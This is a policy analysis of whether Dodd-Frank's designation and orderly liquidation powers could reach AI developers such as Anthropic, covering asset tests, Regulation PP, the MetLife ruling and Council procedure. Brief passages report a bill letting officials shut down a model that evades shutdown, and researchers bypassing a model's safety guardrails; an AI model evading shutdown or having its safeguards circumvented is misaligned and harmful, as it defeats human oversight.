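# Using Dodd-Frank's designation and orderly liquidation powers on an AI developer

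## What Congress created after 2008, and why AI developers raise the question

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The act gave federal authorities two powers over large financial firms that are not banks. Under Title I, a council of regulators can place such a firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while the firm is still healthy. Under Title II, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, can take over a firm that is failing and wind it down outside the bankruptcy courts.

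Congress created these powers with firms like investment banks and insurers in mind. Since late 2025, members of Congress, a Federal Reserve official and several policy groups have been asking what the government should do if a large AI developer runs out of money, and at least one group wants to copy both powers for the AI industry. Here, an AI developer means a company whose main business is training the most capable general-purpose AI models and selling access to them. This definition includes OpenAI and Anthropic but excludes Google, because its main business is advertising.

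### Bankruptcy or improvised rescue

Before 2010, the government had a well-practised way to close a bank. The FDIC would seize it, often on a Friday, and sell or reopen it by Monday. The government had no such power over an investment bank or the parent company of an insurance group. When one of those ran out of cash, officials could leave it to the bankruptcy court or find money to rescue it, and in one week of September 2008 they let one such firm go bankrupt and rescued another.

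Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with roughly $640 billion of assets, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September under Chapter 11, the part of the Bankruptcy Code under which a company reorganizes while it keeps operating. Chapter 11 freezes creditors' claims to give the company time to make a plan. The freeze did little for Lehman, because the Code exempts most derivatives contracts and many short-term secured loans, so those counterparties could cancel their contracts and sell their collateral at once. A bankruptcy judge's job is to deal fairly with the company's own creditors, and nobody in the court was responsible for protecting the wider market. A money market fund called Reserve Primary held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them.

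The government rescued AIG, an insurance group that had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a debt goes bad, on huge quantities of mortgage securities. When rating agencies cut AIG's rating on 15 September, its counterparties demanded collateral that it did not have. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of nearly 80 percent. The Fed made the loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, an emergency lending clause from the 1930s. Officials later said they could not have done the same for Lehman because it lacked good enough collateral, which some economists dispute. The creditors of the two firms got opposite treatment within two days, and no law would have let them predict which treatment they would get.

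The government then improvised more measures. A House resolution on AI bailouts (Casar, 2026) lists some of them: hundreds of billions of dollars that Congress appropriated that autumn, an FDIC guarantee for the debt of banks and their holding companies, and Federal Reserve purchases of more than $1 trillion in mortgage-backed securities. *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2026), counts over 20 programs that Congress created, in addition to the Federal Reserve's own.

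### Two powers, and who holds them

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or the Council) acts first under Dodd-Frank. None of its voting members is a technology regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the Council has 15 members, ten of whom vote: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it; the heads of eight financial regulators; and an insurance expert whom the President appoints.

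The Council's main power is designation, which places a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. Section 113 of the Act allows this if the company's "material financial distress", or the size, mix and interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten the financial stability of the United States. A firm is in material financial distress when it is in imminent danger of insolvency or default. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto. A nonbank financial company is one that is not a bank holding company and that draws at least 85 percent of its revenues from financial activities or has at least 85 percent of its assets related to them. A business that sells access to AI models does not obviously meet this definition.

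Once the Council designates a firm, the Federal Reserve writes and enforces the safety and soundness rules; the Council itself supervises no firms. The Council has also rarely used its powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has designated four nonbank firms since 2010, and all four designations had ended by 2018, MetLife's through a court ruling. It has used its formal power to recommend reforms to a regulator only once, on money market funds in 2012.

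Title II, the orderly liquidation authority, applies when a firm is failing. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to use it, normally on written recommendations from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The FDIC then becomes the receiver, which takes control of the firm, runs or sells its business and pays its creditors. It can move the useful parts into a bridge company, a temporary company it owns, and keep them running while it looks for a buyer. Shareholders and creditors bear the losses. Bankruptcy remains the normal route, and Title II is for failures in which the Secretary finds that bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. The Council need not have designated the firm beforehand, but the firm must be a financial company.

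Congress also narrowed the lending power that the Federal Reserve had used for AIG. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to lend under section 13(3) only with the Treasury Secretary's approval and through programs open to a broad class of borrowers. It may not set up a program to save a single company from bankruptcy. A loan like AIG's would now require new legislation, whether to an insurer or an AI developer.

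The Council's statutory purposes include identifying risks that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace", so it can study an AI developer's finances and report on them to Congress even if it can never designate the company. Another purpose is to stop shareholders and creditors of large financial firms from expecting the government to shield them from losses. AI developers first came up in arguments about that expectation.

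### How AI developers came into it

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event about how the company might borrow to pay for chips. The California station KION quoted her describing "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". She said that if the government backed the loans, lenders would charge less and lend more against a given amount of equity.

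She withdrew the remark that night, writing in a post that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, ruled out a rescue, saying that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?*, from the newsletter cafetechinenglish, includes both replies. By 7 November, unnamed officials were saying that a backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

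OpenAI had asked in writing for several kinds of government help, and it did not withdraw those requests when it withdrew the word "backstop." In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, pointed to two of them. OpenAI wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, and to provide grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law for building up strategic industries. Warren read this as a possible strategy of becoming too entangled with the economy to fail. The evidence for that motive is thin, since many industries ask for tax credits without any such plan. But she reasonably asked the White House whether anyone had drawn up plans for a backstop, and by her account it never answered.

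A loan guarantee is also nearly the opposite of a Title II receivership, because it repays lenders even if the borrower fails, while a receivership leaves them to bear any losses the firm's assets cannot cover. So someone can oppose everything Friar seemed to be asking for and still want an orderly procedure for an AI developer that cannot pay its debts.

People take that day seriously because of the sums involved. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), put OpenAI's commitments at nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Anthropic disclosed its commitments in filings for a stock market listing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amendment of 2 November 2026 disclosed $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, along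 with third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Another amendment eight days later raised the commitments to $900.9 billion.

These are promises to buy and rent over many years, some as late as 2045, rather than loans. Radar Digital, in *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total carries conditions or termination rights. The amount due soonest is probably more informative. According to EconoTimes, in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic may well manage it, because revenue is growing fast (the third quarter alone brought in more than the first half of the year). But the company has to keep growing to pay,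 and some contracts may require payment even for capacity it does not use.

Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked in August 2026 whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail, in remarks reported in Stanciuc's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (2026). On 29 October Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced the House resolution on bailouts. It would not be binding, but it sets out Casar's position that insolvent AI firms should go through ordinary bankruptcy and insolvent financial firms through "orderly resolution processes, as laid out in statute". Dodd-Frank already draws roughly the same distinction. The sponsors' party won control of Congress the following week, and Manríquez, in *'Let Them Fail'* (2026), expects Waters to chair the House committee that oversees financial regulators. In the Senate, Adam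 Schiff planned his own no-bailout resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

### Stability, continuity and control

People who want something like Dodd-Frank for AI developers want at least three different things from it, and a power that achieves one may not help with the others.

Some want to protect the financial system and worry about whoever is owed money. In the scenario Ramzanali describes, private credit funds, which lend on behalf of pension funds, life insurers and others, take heavy losses on AI loans, and banks and other lenders respond by cutting credit to unrelated businesses. Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers also own stakes in one another, so trouble at one quickly reaches the rest. For similar reasons, West (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, asked for stronger oversight of AI financing by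 financial regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thinks the comparison with banks is wrong because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He is right that an AI developer has no depositors who can all ask for their money back on the same morning. But losses could still spread as Ramzanali describes if they were large enough at lenders who have borrowed heavily themselves, and how large they would be is an empirical matter.

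Others care about continuity, which means keeping a service running for the people who depend on it. New Consensus, in *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, warns that hospitals, power grids, banks and government agencies could lose a critical supplier overnight. The group proposes a new council to designate technology firms that customers could not easily replace, and an "FDIC-Tech" that would seize a failed one and operate it as a bridge entity. Its argument relies on a comparison with Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, under which a company normally stops trading and a trustee sells what is left. That seems too pessimistic, because a developer with paying customers would more likely file under Chapter 11 and stay open, provided that somebody kept paying for its computing. Sacks's remark about five companies is also relevant here. If customers can switch to a rival's model within days, continuity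 is a small problem, though their switching would not help the failed company's lenders.

The third aim is control over dangerous technology. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. New Consensus fears that a foreign adversary could buy the weights cheaply in a bankruptcy sale. But most proposals for control are unrelated to insolvency. Under a bipartisan House bill described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model. Events that might justify an order include a model evading shutdown and conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A company could meet these conditions whether or not it was solvent.

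These aims can also conflict. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, after Amazon researchers bypassed the safety guardrails on one of them. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an account by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the government took almost 20 days to withdraw the order. The order put control ahead of continuity, even though Anthropic was nowhere near failing. A receiver selling a failed developer's weights would face a similar conflict, because creditors want the highest bidder and a security official may want to exclude that bidder.

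Congress wrote Dodd-Frank for the first aim, protecting financial stability. Most of the 11 factors that the Council must weigh before a designation concern borrowing, lending and financial assets, and even the catch-all for other "risk-related factors" is limited to whether the firm could threaten financial stability. The law provides for continuity only as a means to that end, letting the FDIC keep a failed firm's operations going in a bridge company because an abrupt stop might hurt markets. Neither title addresses control, so an official who feared that thieves were about to steal a solvent developer's weights could not use either one to stop them.

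## Testing whether an AI developer counts as a financial company

An official can use either power on an AI developer only if the developer meets Dodd-Frank's definition of a financial company, no matter how much harm its failure might do. AI developers don't meet the revenue test, because they earn nearly all their money by selling access to software. A developer that has just raised a lot of money might meet the asset test, because it may own little besides short-term securities.

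### The tests in Title I and Title II

Under section 102 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a company is "predominantly engaged in financial activities" if at least 85 percent of its revenues or assets, including those of its subsidiaries, are tied to activities that are "financial in nature". Congress took the meaning of that phrase from section 4(k) of the Bank Holding Company Act, which lists the businesses that certain owners of banks may also run.

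The Federal Reserve's detailed rules are in *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013), published in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The Council may use either of the company's two most recently completed fiscal years, so one qualifying balance sheet can keep a company eligible for two years. The Council may also decide on "all the facts and circumstances", which would let it use a balance sheet from the middle of a year, but the threshold would still be 85 percent.

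Title II's test is based on revenue, not assets. Under the U.S. Code's *Orderly Liquidation Authority*, a company cannot be predominantly financial if its financial activities bring in less than 85 percent of its revenues. The FDIC's rule, in eCFR's *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto*, uses the same two-year window and likewise allows a determination based on facts and circumstances.

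The Title II list of activities has one addition, acting as a finder, which counts as "incidental" to finance. A finder brings buyers and sellers together for deals they negotiate themselves. A shopping feature inside a chatbot might qualify, as long as the developer did not own the goods or handle their delivery. But the referral fees would have to be almost six times the rest of the developer's revenue for it to count as a financial company.

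A company with a software business and large financial assets could therefore count as a financial company under Title I but not under Title II.

### Counting the assets

Regulation PP excludes cash, meaning currency and bank deposits, from both financial assets and total assets. It counts cash equivalents as financial assets. These are holdings that a company can turn into a known amount of cash almost immediately, such as money market fund shares and Treasury bills that mature in less than three months. Under the rule, a company has no way to argue that its cash equivalents are unrelated to finance.

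The test also excludes goodwill, the amount a company paid for other businesses beyond the value of their identifiable assets. Other intangible assets count as financial or nonfinancial depending on the transaction that produced them.

The rule sets a presumption for two more items, which the company can try to rebut. One is receivables, the bills that customers have not yet paid, which the rule presumes relate to the financial activity of extending credit. An AI developer that invoices its customers monthly should be able to show that it is just waiting to be paid for a service. That would be harder to show if it gave struggling customers years to pay.

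The other is minority stakes, meaning investments in companies that the developer does not consolidate in its accounts. The developer can rebut this presumption with evidence that it does not hold the shares as part of merchant banking or investing for others, that the company it invested in does not have a financial business, or that the shares do not otherwise relate to a financial activity. The rule joins these points with "or", but a cautious developer would try to prove all of them. A stake in a chip supplier looks easy to defend, but a venture fund that buys into start-ups to sell at a profit does not, because the rule's description of merchant banking includes investing "for the purpose of appreciation and ultimate resale".

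Suppose a hypothetical developer has $100 billion of assets. It raised money recently and rents most of its computing, so it owns little equipment.

| Asset ($ billion) | Amount | Counts in the total | Financial on the presumptions | Financial after rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash equivalents | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Receivables | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Minority stakes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
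| Equipment | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Goodwill | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 100 | 93 | 83 | 62 |

If both presumptions apply, the ratio is 83/93, or 89 percent, and the developer is eligible for designation. If the developer fully rebuts both, the ratio falls to 62/93, or 67 percent, and it is no longer eligible.

The threshold is 85 percent of $93 billion, or about $79 billion, so the developer only has to show that $4 billion of the $21 billion in receivables and minority stakes should not count as financial. Showing that the receivables are ordinary trade bills would by itself bring the ratio down to 76 percent. A Council that relied on the presumptions would probably lose this argument.

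Cash equivalents are a firmer basis, but the developer controls how many it holds. If it spends $4 billion of them on chips, it falls below 85 percent even if both presumptions stand. It could also move a little over $26 billion into bank deposits, which the rule does not count. That move would change the company's legal status without making it safer or riskier.

Fundraising works in the opposite direction. After a full rebuttal, the hypothetical developer's total assets include $31 billion of nonfinancial assets. It would reach 85 percent again if it held about $176 billion of cash equivalents, which is $114 billion more than it has now and no longer an implausible sum for a young company to raise.

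### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh 2026), a commentary on the company's S-1, the registration statement for its planned stock market listing. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) found that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more.

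The revenue tests are easy to apply, and Anthropic fails them by a wide margin. They currently cover fiscal years 2024, when its revenue was $386 million, and 2025, when it was $4.6 billion. For financial activities to make up 85 percent of its 2025 revenue, Anthropic would have needed to earn about $26 billion from them on top of what it earned from its models.

The 2026 figures will be no closer to meeting Title II's revenue test. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, joked that Anthropic is "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig" because its first-half interest income of $1.1 billion exceeded its operating loss. But first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, so even if all the interest counted as revenue from a financial activity, it would make up only about 6 percent of the total, far too little to pass.

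Kedrosky's joke is closer to the law on assets. He splits the June total into $112 billion of cash and equivalents and $19 billion of short-term investments. (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully 2026, gives a total of $122 billion, which does not fit that split.) If all $131.7 billion counted as financial, Anthropic would pass the asset test as long as its other assets, excluding goodwill and anything presumed financial, were under about $23 billion.

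Three facts could change that result:

- **Bank deposits.** The $112 billion combines cash, which the rule ignores, with cash equivalents, which it counts. If $30 billion of it were in bank accounts, the limit on other assets would fall from $23 billion to about $18 billion.
- **Short-term investments.** Regulation PP has no line for securities that mature too late to be cash equivalents. A corporate bond is arguably an investment in an unconsolidated company, and so presumptively financial, while a one-year Treasury bill fits that description badly. The Council would probably count them all, since it would be odd for a three-month bill to be financial and a one-year bill not. If none of them counted, the ratio could not get above about 85 percent even if Anthropic owned nothing else at all.
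- **Leased computers.** Anthropic has bought very little equipment, and Tully puts its capital spending for the half-year at just $482 million. But when a long lease begins, accounting standards generally require the tenant to record the right to use the property as an asset. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google's AI chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom. If even a modest part of that reached the balance sheet, the ratio would drop below 85 percent.

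The Council also has to use balance sheets from the end of a fiscal year, except under the facts-and-circumstances route, and most of this money arrived after the last fiscal year ended. Working backwards from Parekh's figures for financing and operating cash flow and Tully's for capital spending gives Anthropic roughly $17 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025. It could have passed the test on that balance sheet only if its other assets were about $3 billion or less, and they may well have been higher.

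The new money will first appear in Anthropic's year-end figures for 31 December 2026. If Anthropic passes the test on that date, it stays eligible until the end of 2028. Tully expected the listing to raise about another $100 billion. If it did, and all of that money counted as financial assets, the limit on other assets would rise to about $41 billion. But Tully also reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centers instead of renting them, and every dollar it moves from Treasury bills into chips lowers the ratio.

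Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that a few balance-sheet entries would decide whether it counts as a financial company. OpenAI is harder to test because it has not yet gone public, though Parekh expects it to list next year. A developer that had put its money into its own data centers would clearly fail the test.

A developer is therefore most likely to pass the asset test just after a large funding round, when it can pay its bills for a long time. By the time it is close to failure, it will have spent the cash equivalents that made it eligible. The two-year window reduces this problem a little, but a company that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to computing can spend all the money from a funding round in two years.

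### Hooks in the list of financial activities

Cash aside, some of what an AI developer sells might be financial in nature. The list of financial activities in Regulation PP's appendix is broad, and includes courier services for checks, real estate appraisal and some kinds of career counseling.

Data processing looks like the best fit. The appendix covers processing, storing and transmitting data "by any technological means", as well as databases and advice, if the data are "financial, banking or economic". When a bank pays to have a model read loan applications, the developer is processing financial data for a fee. "Economic" data could also include, perhaps, a retailer's sales forecasts.

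The entry would easily catch a company that sold models only to banks and hedge funds. A general-purpose developer would struggle to meet the 85 percent threshold, because all its nonfinancial uses together could bring in no more than 15 percent of revenue, and programming alone probably brings in more than that. Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. Source code does not count as financial data just because the programmer works at a bank.

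The list also includes financial advice, defined broadly to cover investment advice to anyone, general economic information and forecasts, tax planning and preparation, and courses on managing personal finances. People use chatbots for all of these. But a subscriber pays one monthly fee for help with tax, homework and recipes, and the rule contains no method for dividing it up. The rule covers revenue derived "directly or indirectly" from a financial activity, so the Council could try to allocate fees by the share of conversations on each subject. Billing by usage might give it better data. According to Kedrosky, about 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay that way, though their bills don't show what they used the service for. Under any plausible allocation, a general-purpose assistant would earn far less than 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities.

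Management consulting takes more work to rule out. Advice to banks and other depository institutions counts as financial whatever the subject, and so does advice to any other company on financial, economic, accounting or audit matters. For the rest of a firm's consulting, the appendix includes "up to 30 percent" of the revenue, and that phrase has two possible meanings:

- If 30 cents of each such dollar counts, a firm that did nothing but consulting would need about 79 percent of its work to be on the financial side.
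- If such work counts in full until it makes up 30 percent of the firm's revenue, 55 percent would be enough.

A later entry in the same appendix may make this arithmetic unnecessary. It covers activities that the Federal Reserve lets bank holding companies do abroad, including management consulting. The consulting can be for any person and on nonfinancial matters, as long as it is advisory and gives the consultant no control over the client. The FDIC's rule for Title II has the same entry. If selling access to a model were management consulting, nearly all of a developer's business revenue could count as financial under both titles.

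The management consulting entry is the broadest basis on the list for treating an AI developer as a financial company, but the argument would probably fail. Management consulting ordinarily means advising people on how to run an organization, whereas a model that writes a program or translates a contract is doing the work itself. The entry covers only advisory services, so the argument gets weaker as developers sell more agents that carry out whole tasks. Reading the entry this broadly would also make most software companies with a business chatbot financial companies, and nothing suggests that Congress wanted that.

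Another listed financial activity, arranging or facilitating transactions for other people, could matter more in future, because an AI agent that pays invoices or books flights does something like it. Developers do not now earn most of their money from commissions on such payments, but if they did, the revenue tests would become relevant. Dodd-Frank's separate powers over payment systems have a looser definition that might apply sooner.

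The same legal grounds can also raise the asset ratio. After a full rebuttal, the hypothetical developer has $62 billion of financial assets, and the test requires $79 billion. Servers that process bank data, and money customers owe for that processing, arguably relate to a financial activity. But the Council would have to tie $17 billion of the remaining $31 billion, or about 55 percent, to finance. Few general-purpose developers are likely to do that much of their business in finance.

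### "Related to" after MetLife and *Loper Bright*

Whether an AI developer counts as a financial company depends mostly on how closely an asset must be connected to a financial activity to be "related to" it. One court has considered this question. In 2016, it rejected the insurer MetLife's argument that it was ineligible for designation, but struck down the designation because the Council had departed from its own guidance and ignored the cost of designation.

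More than 30 percent of MetLife's assets and more than 25 percent of its revenues were outside the United States. The section 4(k) list describes insurance "in any State", so MetLife argued that its foreign insurance was not a financial activity and that the company therefore fell short of the 85 percent threshold. Collyer (2016) rejected this argument in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, holding that the foreign business qualified under a part of the list that covers insurers' investments. She added that, "at a bare minimum", the foreign subsidiaries were assets related to MetLife's domestic financial business.

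MetLife wanted a stricter standard, under which an asset had to be directly attributable to a financial activity. Collyer pointed out that those words are not in the statute. She wrote that the ordinary meaning of "related to" is broad, and that some bearing on the activity or connection with it is enough.

An official could use that reading to defend the treatment of cash equivalents. A money market fund invests for others, which is on the list, and a share in the fund has some connection with that activity. But MetLife's foreign assets could relate to its own enormous insurance business at home. An AI developer has no financial business of its own, so the official would have to argue that an asset qualifies by relating to somebody else's financial activity. The statute does not rule that out, since it does not specify who must carry on the activity. But an office building relates to its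 landlord's mortgage in much the same way, so this argument would leave hardly any asset nonfinancial. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 1995 when it declined to read the words "relate to" in pension law to their furthest extent.

For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

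Collyer's reading should survive that change, because she relied on the ordinary meaning of the words and on earlier cases about them. But it was a fallback argument in a trial court's opinion, so no other judge has to follow it. One of the Council's arguments in the case was that the Federal Reserve alone has authority to interpret the Bank Holding Company Act, and a judge today would be much less inclined to treat that as settling the question.

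The rule on cash equivalents is easier to defend in court than most agency interpretations, because section 102 orders the Federal Reserve to set, by regulation, "the requirements for determining if a company is predominantly engaged in financial activities". *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give agencies this kind of discretion. The judge then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Congress appears to have left details such as how to count Treasury bills to the Federal Reserve.

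A developer would reply that the Federal Reserve may set requirements for applying the definition but may not enlarge it. It would argue that a software company's spare cash, held to pay for computing, is unrelated to any activity on the section 4(k) list. It could add that nobody would ordinarily describe a company that trains AI models as predominantly engaged in finance, and that courts expect clear words from Congress before an agency takes charge of a major new industry. The developer could probably still challenge the rule despite its age. The Supreme Court held in *Corner Post*, another 2024 case, that the six-year limit for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation injures the challenger, so a company founded in 2021 could challenge a rule from 2013.

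The Council would probably win if the developer had a real financial business and its cash equivalents only pushed it over the threshold. The Council would more likely lose if the developer had cash equivalents but no financial business.

In ruling against MetLife on this issue, Collyer refused to consider arguments that the company had not first made to the Council, so an AI developer has to present its rebuttal during the designation process. The Council also cited, as evidence against MetLife, the insurer's own statement to the Federal Reserve in 2000 that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were in financial businesses. An AI developer's record suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's industry code on its cover page as 7372, prepackaged software.

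### Side doors

Section 113(c) of Dodd-Frank is an anti-evasion clause for companies that arrange their affairs to avoid the Council's authority. As codified, it applies to any US company, without an 85 percent test. But the Council must find that the company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" Title I, and that its financial activities *would* threaten financial stability. An ordinary designation requires only that the company *could* threaten it. The Council decides by the usual two-thirds vote and must then explain its decision to Congress.

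The clause suits a company that runs a large lending business and keeps it just under the threshold, but not an AI developer, which is organized to train and sell models. Even a successful use of the clause would cover only the developer's financial activities, not its models or data centers. The developer could be required to move those financial activities into a separate holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve.

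The clause also excludes a company's internal treasury and investment functions, so it would not cover the easiest way around the asset test, which is to move money from Treasury bills into bank deposits.

A developer could also cite that exclusion in an argument about the main definition, as evidence that Congress did not regard managing one's own cash as a financial business. The Council would answer that Congress put the exclusion in the anti-evasion clause but not in section 102, so it must have meant section 102 to count such assets. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has chosen between them.

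The powers could more realistically apply to a financing subsidiary. Suppose a developer sets up a company that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to its parent. Lending is a financial activity, and so is leasing equipment for at least 90 days on a "nonoperating" basis, which roughly means that the owner does not run or maintain the equipment. If the subsidiary earned all its revenue from such leases, it would be a financial company under both titles, whether or not its parent was one. The parent's ratio would barely change, because consolidated accounts leave out rent paid between companies in the same group.

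The Council could then designate the subsidiary, and the FDIC could wind it down under Title II if it failed and the other conditions were met. This might be quite useful to someone worried about lenders, since the subsidiary holds the debt. It would do little for continuity or control, because the receiver would have the chips and the lease while the parent kept the staff, the customers and the model weights.

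The last route into Title II is designation under Title I. Title II's definition of a financial company includes any nonbank financial company that the Federal Reserve already supervises, with no revenue test. A developer that qualifies on its assets, and that the Council then designates, could therefore be put into orderly liquidation even if all its revenue came from selling access to models. If its directors opposed a receivership, a federal judge would review whether the Treasury Secretary had reasonably treated it as a financial company, and the existing designation would largely settle that question.

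It is less clear that a developer brought in under the anti-evasion clause would count as a financial company under Title II. Title II borrows its wording from Title I, which defines a supervised company as "a nonbank financial company" that the Council has designated. Regulation PP adds "or other company", which would cover a company brought in for evasion, but the Federal Reserve wrote that definition for Title I, and a developer would certainly contest its use in Title II.

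The Council would have to make an ordinary designation while the developer still held enough assets of the right kind to pass the asset test. Suppose the Council designates a developer in 2027 because it held mostly Treasury bills at the end of 2026, and the developer runs out of money in 2030. By then it fails the asset test, and it never passed the revenue test, so only the designation keeps Title II available. The Council must review each designation every year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the standards. The developer would surely argue that it stopped being a financial company when it spent the money. But rescinding takes the same two-thirds vote as designating, so a divided Council would leave the designation in place.

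By the time the developer is visibly in trouble, it will probably be too late for the Council to designate it. Officials would have to act while the developer looked safest and explain why a company with more than $100 billion in hand could threaten the financial system.

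## Designating a company and supervising it afterwards

If the Council concludes that an AI developer passed the 85 percent asset test on its balance sheet for 31 December 2026, the developer is only eligible for designation. To designate it, the Council must also find that the company could threaten financial stability, take it through two stages of review, and vote for designation twice by a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury Secretary. The Federal Reserve then has to write rules for the company.

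### Two grounds and ten factors

Section 113 gives the Council two grounds for designating a company. Under the first, the Council assumes that the company is in material financial distress and asks whether that distress could threaten U.S. financial stability. The Council used this ground for all four of its past designations, and it suits an official who is worried about a developer's lenders.

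The second ground does not require the company to be in distress. The Council asks whether what the company does could itself endanger financial stability, because of the kind of business it is, how big or concentrated it has become, how its activities combine, or how closely they tie it to other firms. If most traders in a market relied on one developer's model and it led them all to sell at once, the developer could meet this test even if it were highly profitable.

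Both grounds depend on what counts as a threat to financial stability, which the statute does not define. The Council currently takes it to mean events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The Council's proposal of 25 March 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), would raise the threshold to an impairment bad enough to inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy. Under either definition the harm has to pass through the financial system, so an outage that stopped work in thousands of offices would not count unless it also disrupted lending or financial markets.

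The U.S. Code lists ten factors that the Council must consider, plus a catch-all for other risk-related factors. About half apply at least partly to an AI developer.

| Factor | Purchase on an AI developer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Some | Depends on how much it has borrowed |
| Off-balance-sheet exposures | Strong | Long contracts to buy or rent computing |
| Dealings with significant banks and nonbank financial companies | Some | Loans from banks and credit funds count, but ties to chipmakers do not |
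| Importance as a source of credit and liquidity | Almost none | It sells a service and lends very little |
| Credit for low-income, minority or underserved communities | None | It does not lend to them |
| Assets managed for others | None | It invests its own money |
| Nature, size, concentration and interconnectedness of activities | Strong | Few rivals and many dependent customers |
| Existing supervision by financial regulators | Strong | It has no such supervisor |
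| Amount and nature of financial assets | Weak | Large holdings, but mostly very safe ones |
| Liabilities, including short-term funding | Some | Large bills fall due soon, but few lenders can demand their money overnight |

Off-balance-sheet exposures would probably matter most. Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in spending commitments would count, because they are not yet debts in its accounts. The company could object that Congress meant guarantees and derivatives, not ordinary purchase contracts. But the word "exposures" is broad, and the Council's proposal says that leverage can arise from off-balance-sheet obligations.

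The factor on existing supervision also favors designation, since no financial regulator oversees the company's overall soundness. A stock market listing would not change that, because Dodd-Frank treats the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as the primary regulator of brokers, funds and investment advisers, not of every company that sells shares.

The factor on financial assets is awkward for the Council because the Treasury bills that make a developer eligible for designation are also good evidence that it can pay its debts.

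The Council only has to consider each factor, so it can designate a company even if several don't apply. But if three or four barely apply, the developer could more easily argue that Congress had a different kind of business in mind.

### From first notice to final vote

The 2023 guidance and the 2026 proposal both divide the review into two stages. In Stage 1, the preliminary review, the Council's staff work from public information and information other regulators already have. The Council must notify the company at least 60 days before it votes on whether to go further. The Council can't demand documents at this stage, but the company may volunteer them, meet the staff and ask which public sources they are using. For an unlisted AI developer, those sources might amount to press reports and a few court filings, though a developer that has filed for a listing has already published most of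 what the staff need for Stage 1.

If the Council votes to continue, Stage 2 begins with a formal notice and a request for information, which can cover funding terms, exposures to counterparties, strategic plans and transactions within the group. The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that Dodd-Frank created to gather data for the Council, generally collects the answers. For a developer, the most useful documents would be the computing contracts, especially the clauses on termination and on payment for unused capacity. Stage 2 has no time limit. The Council tells the company when it considers the evidence complete.

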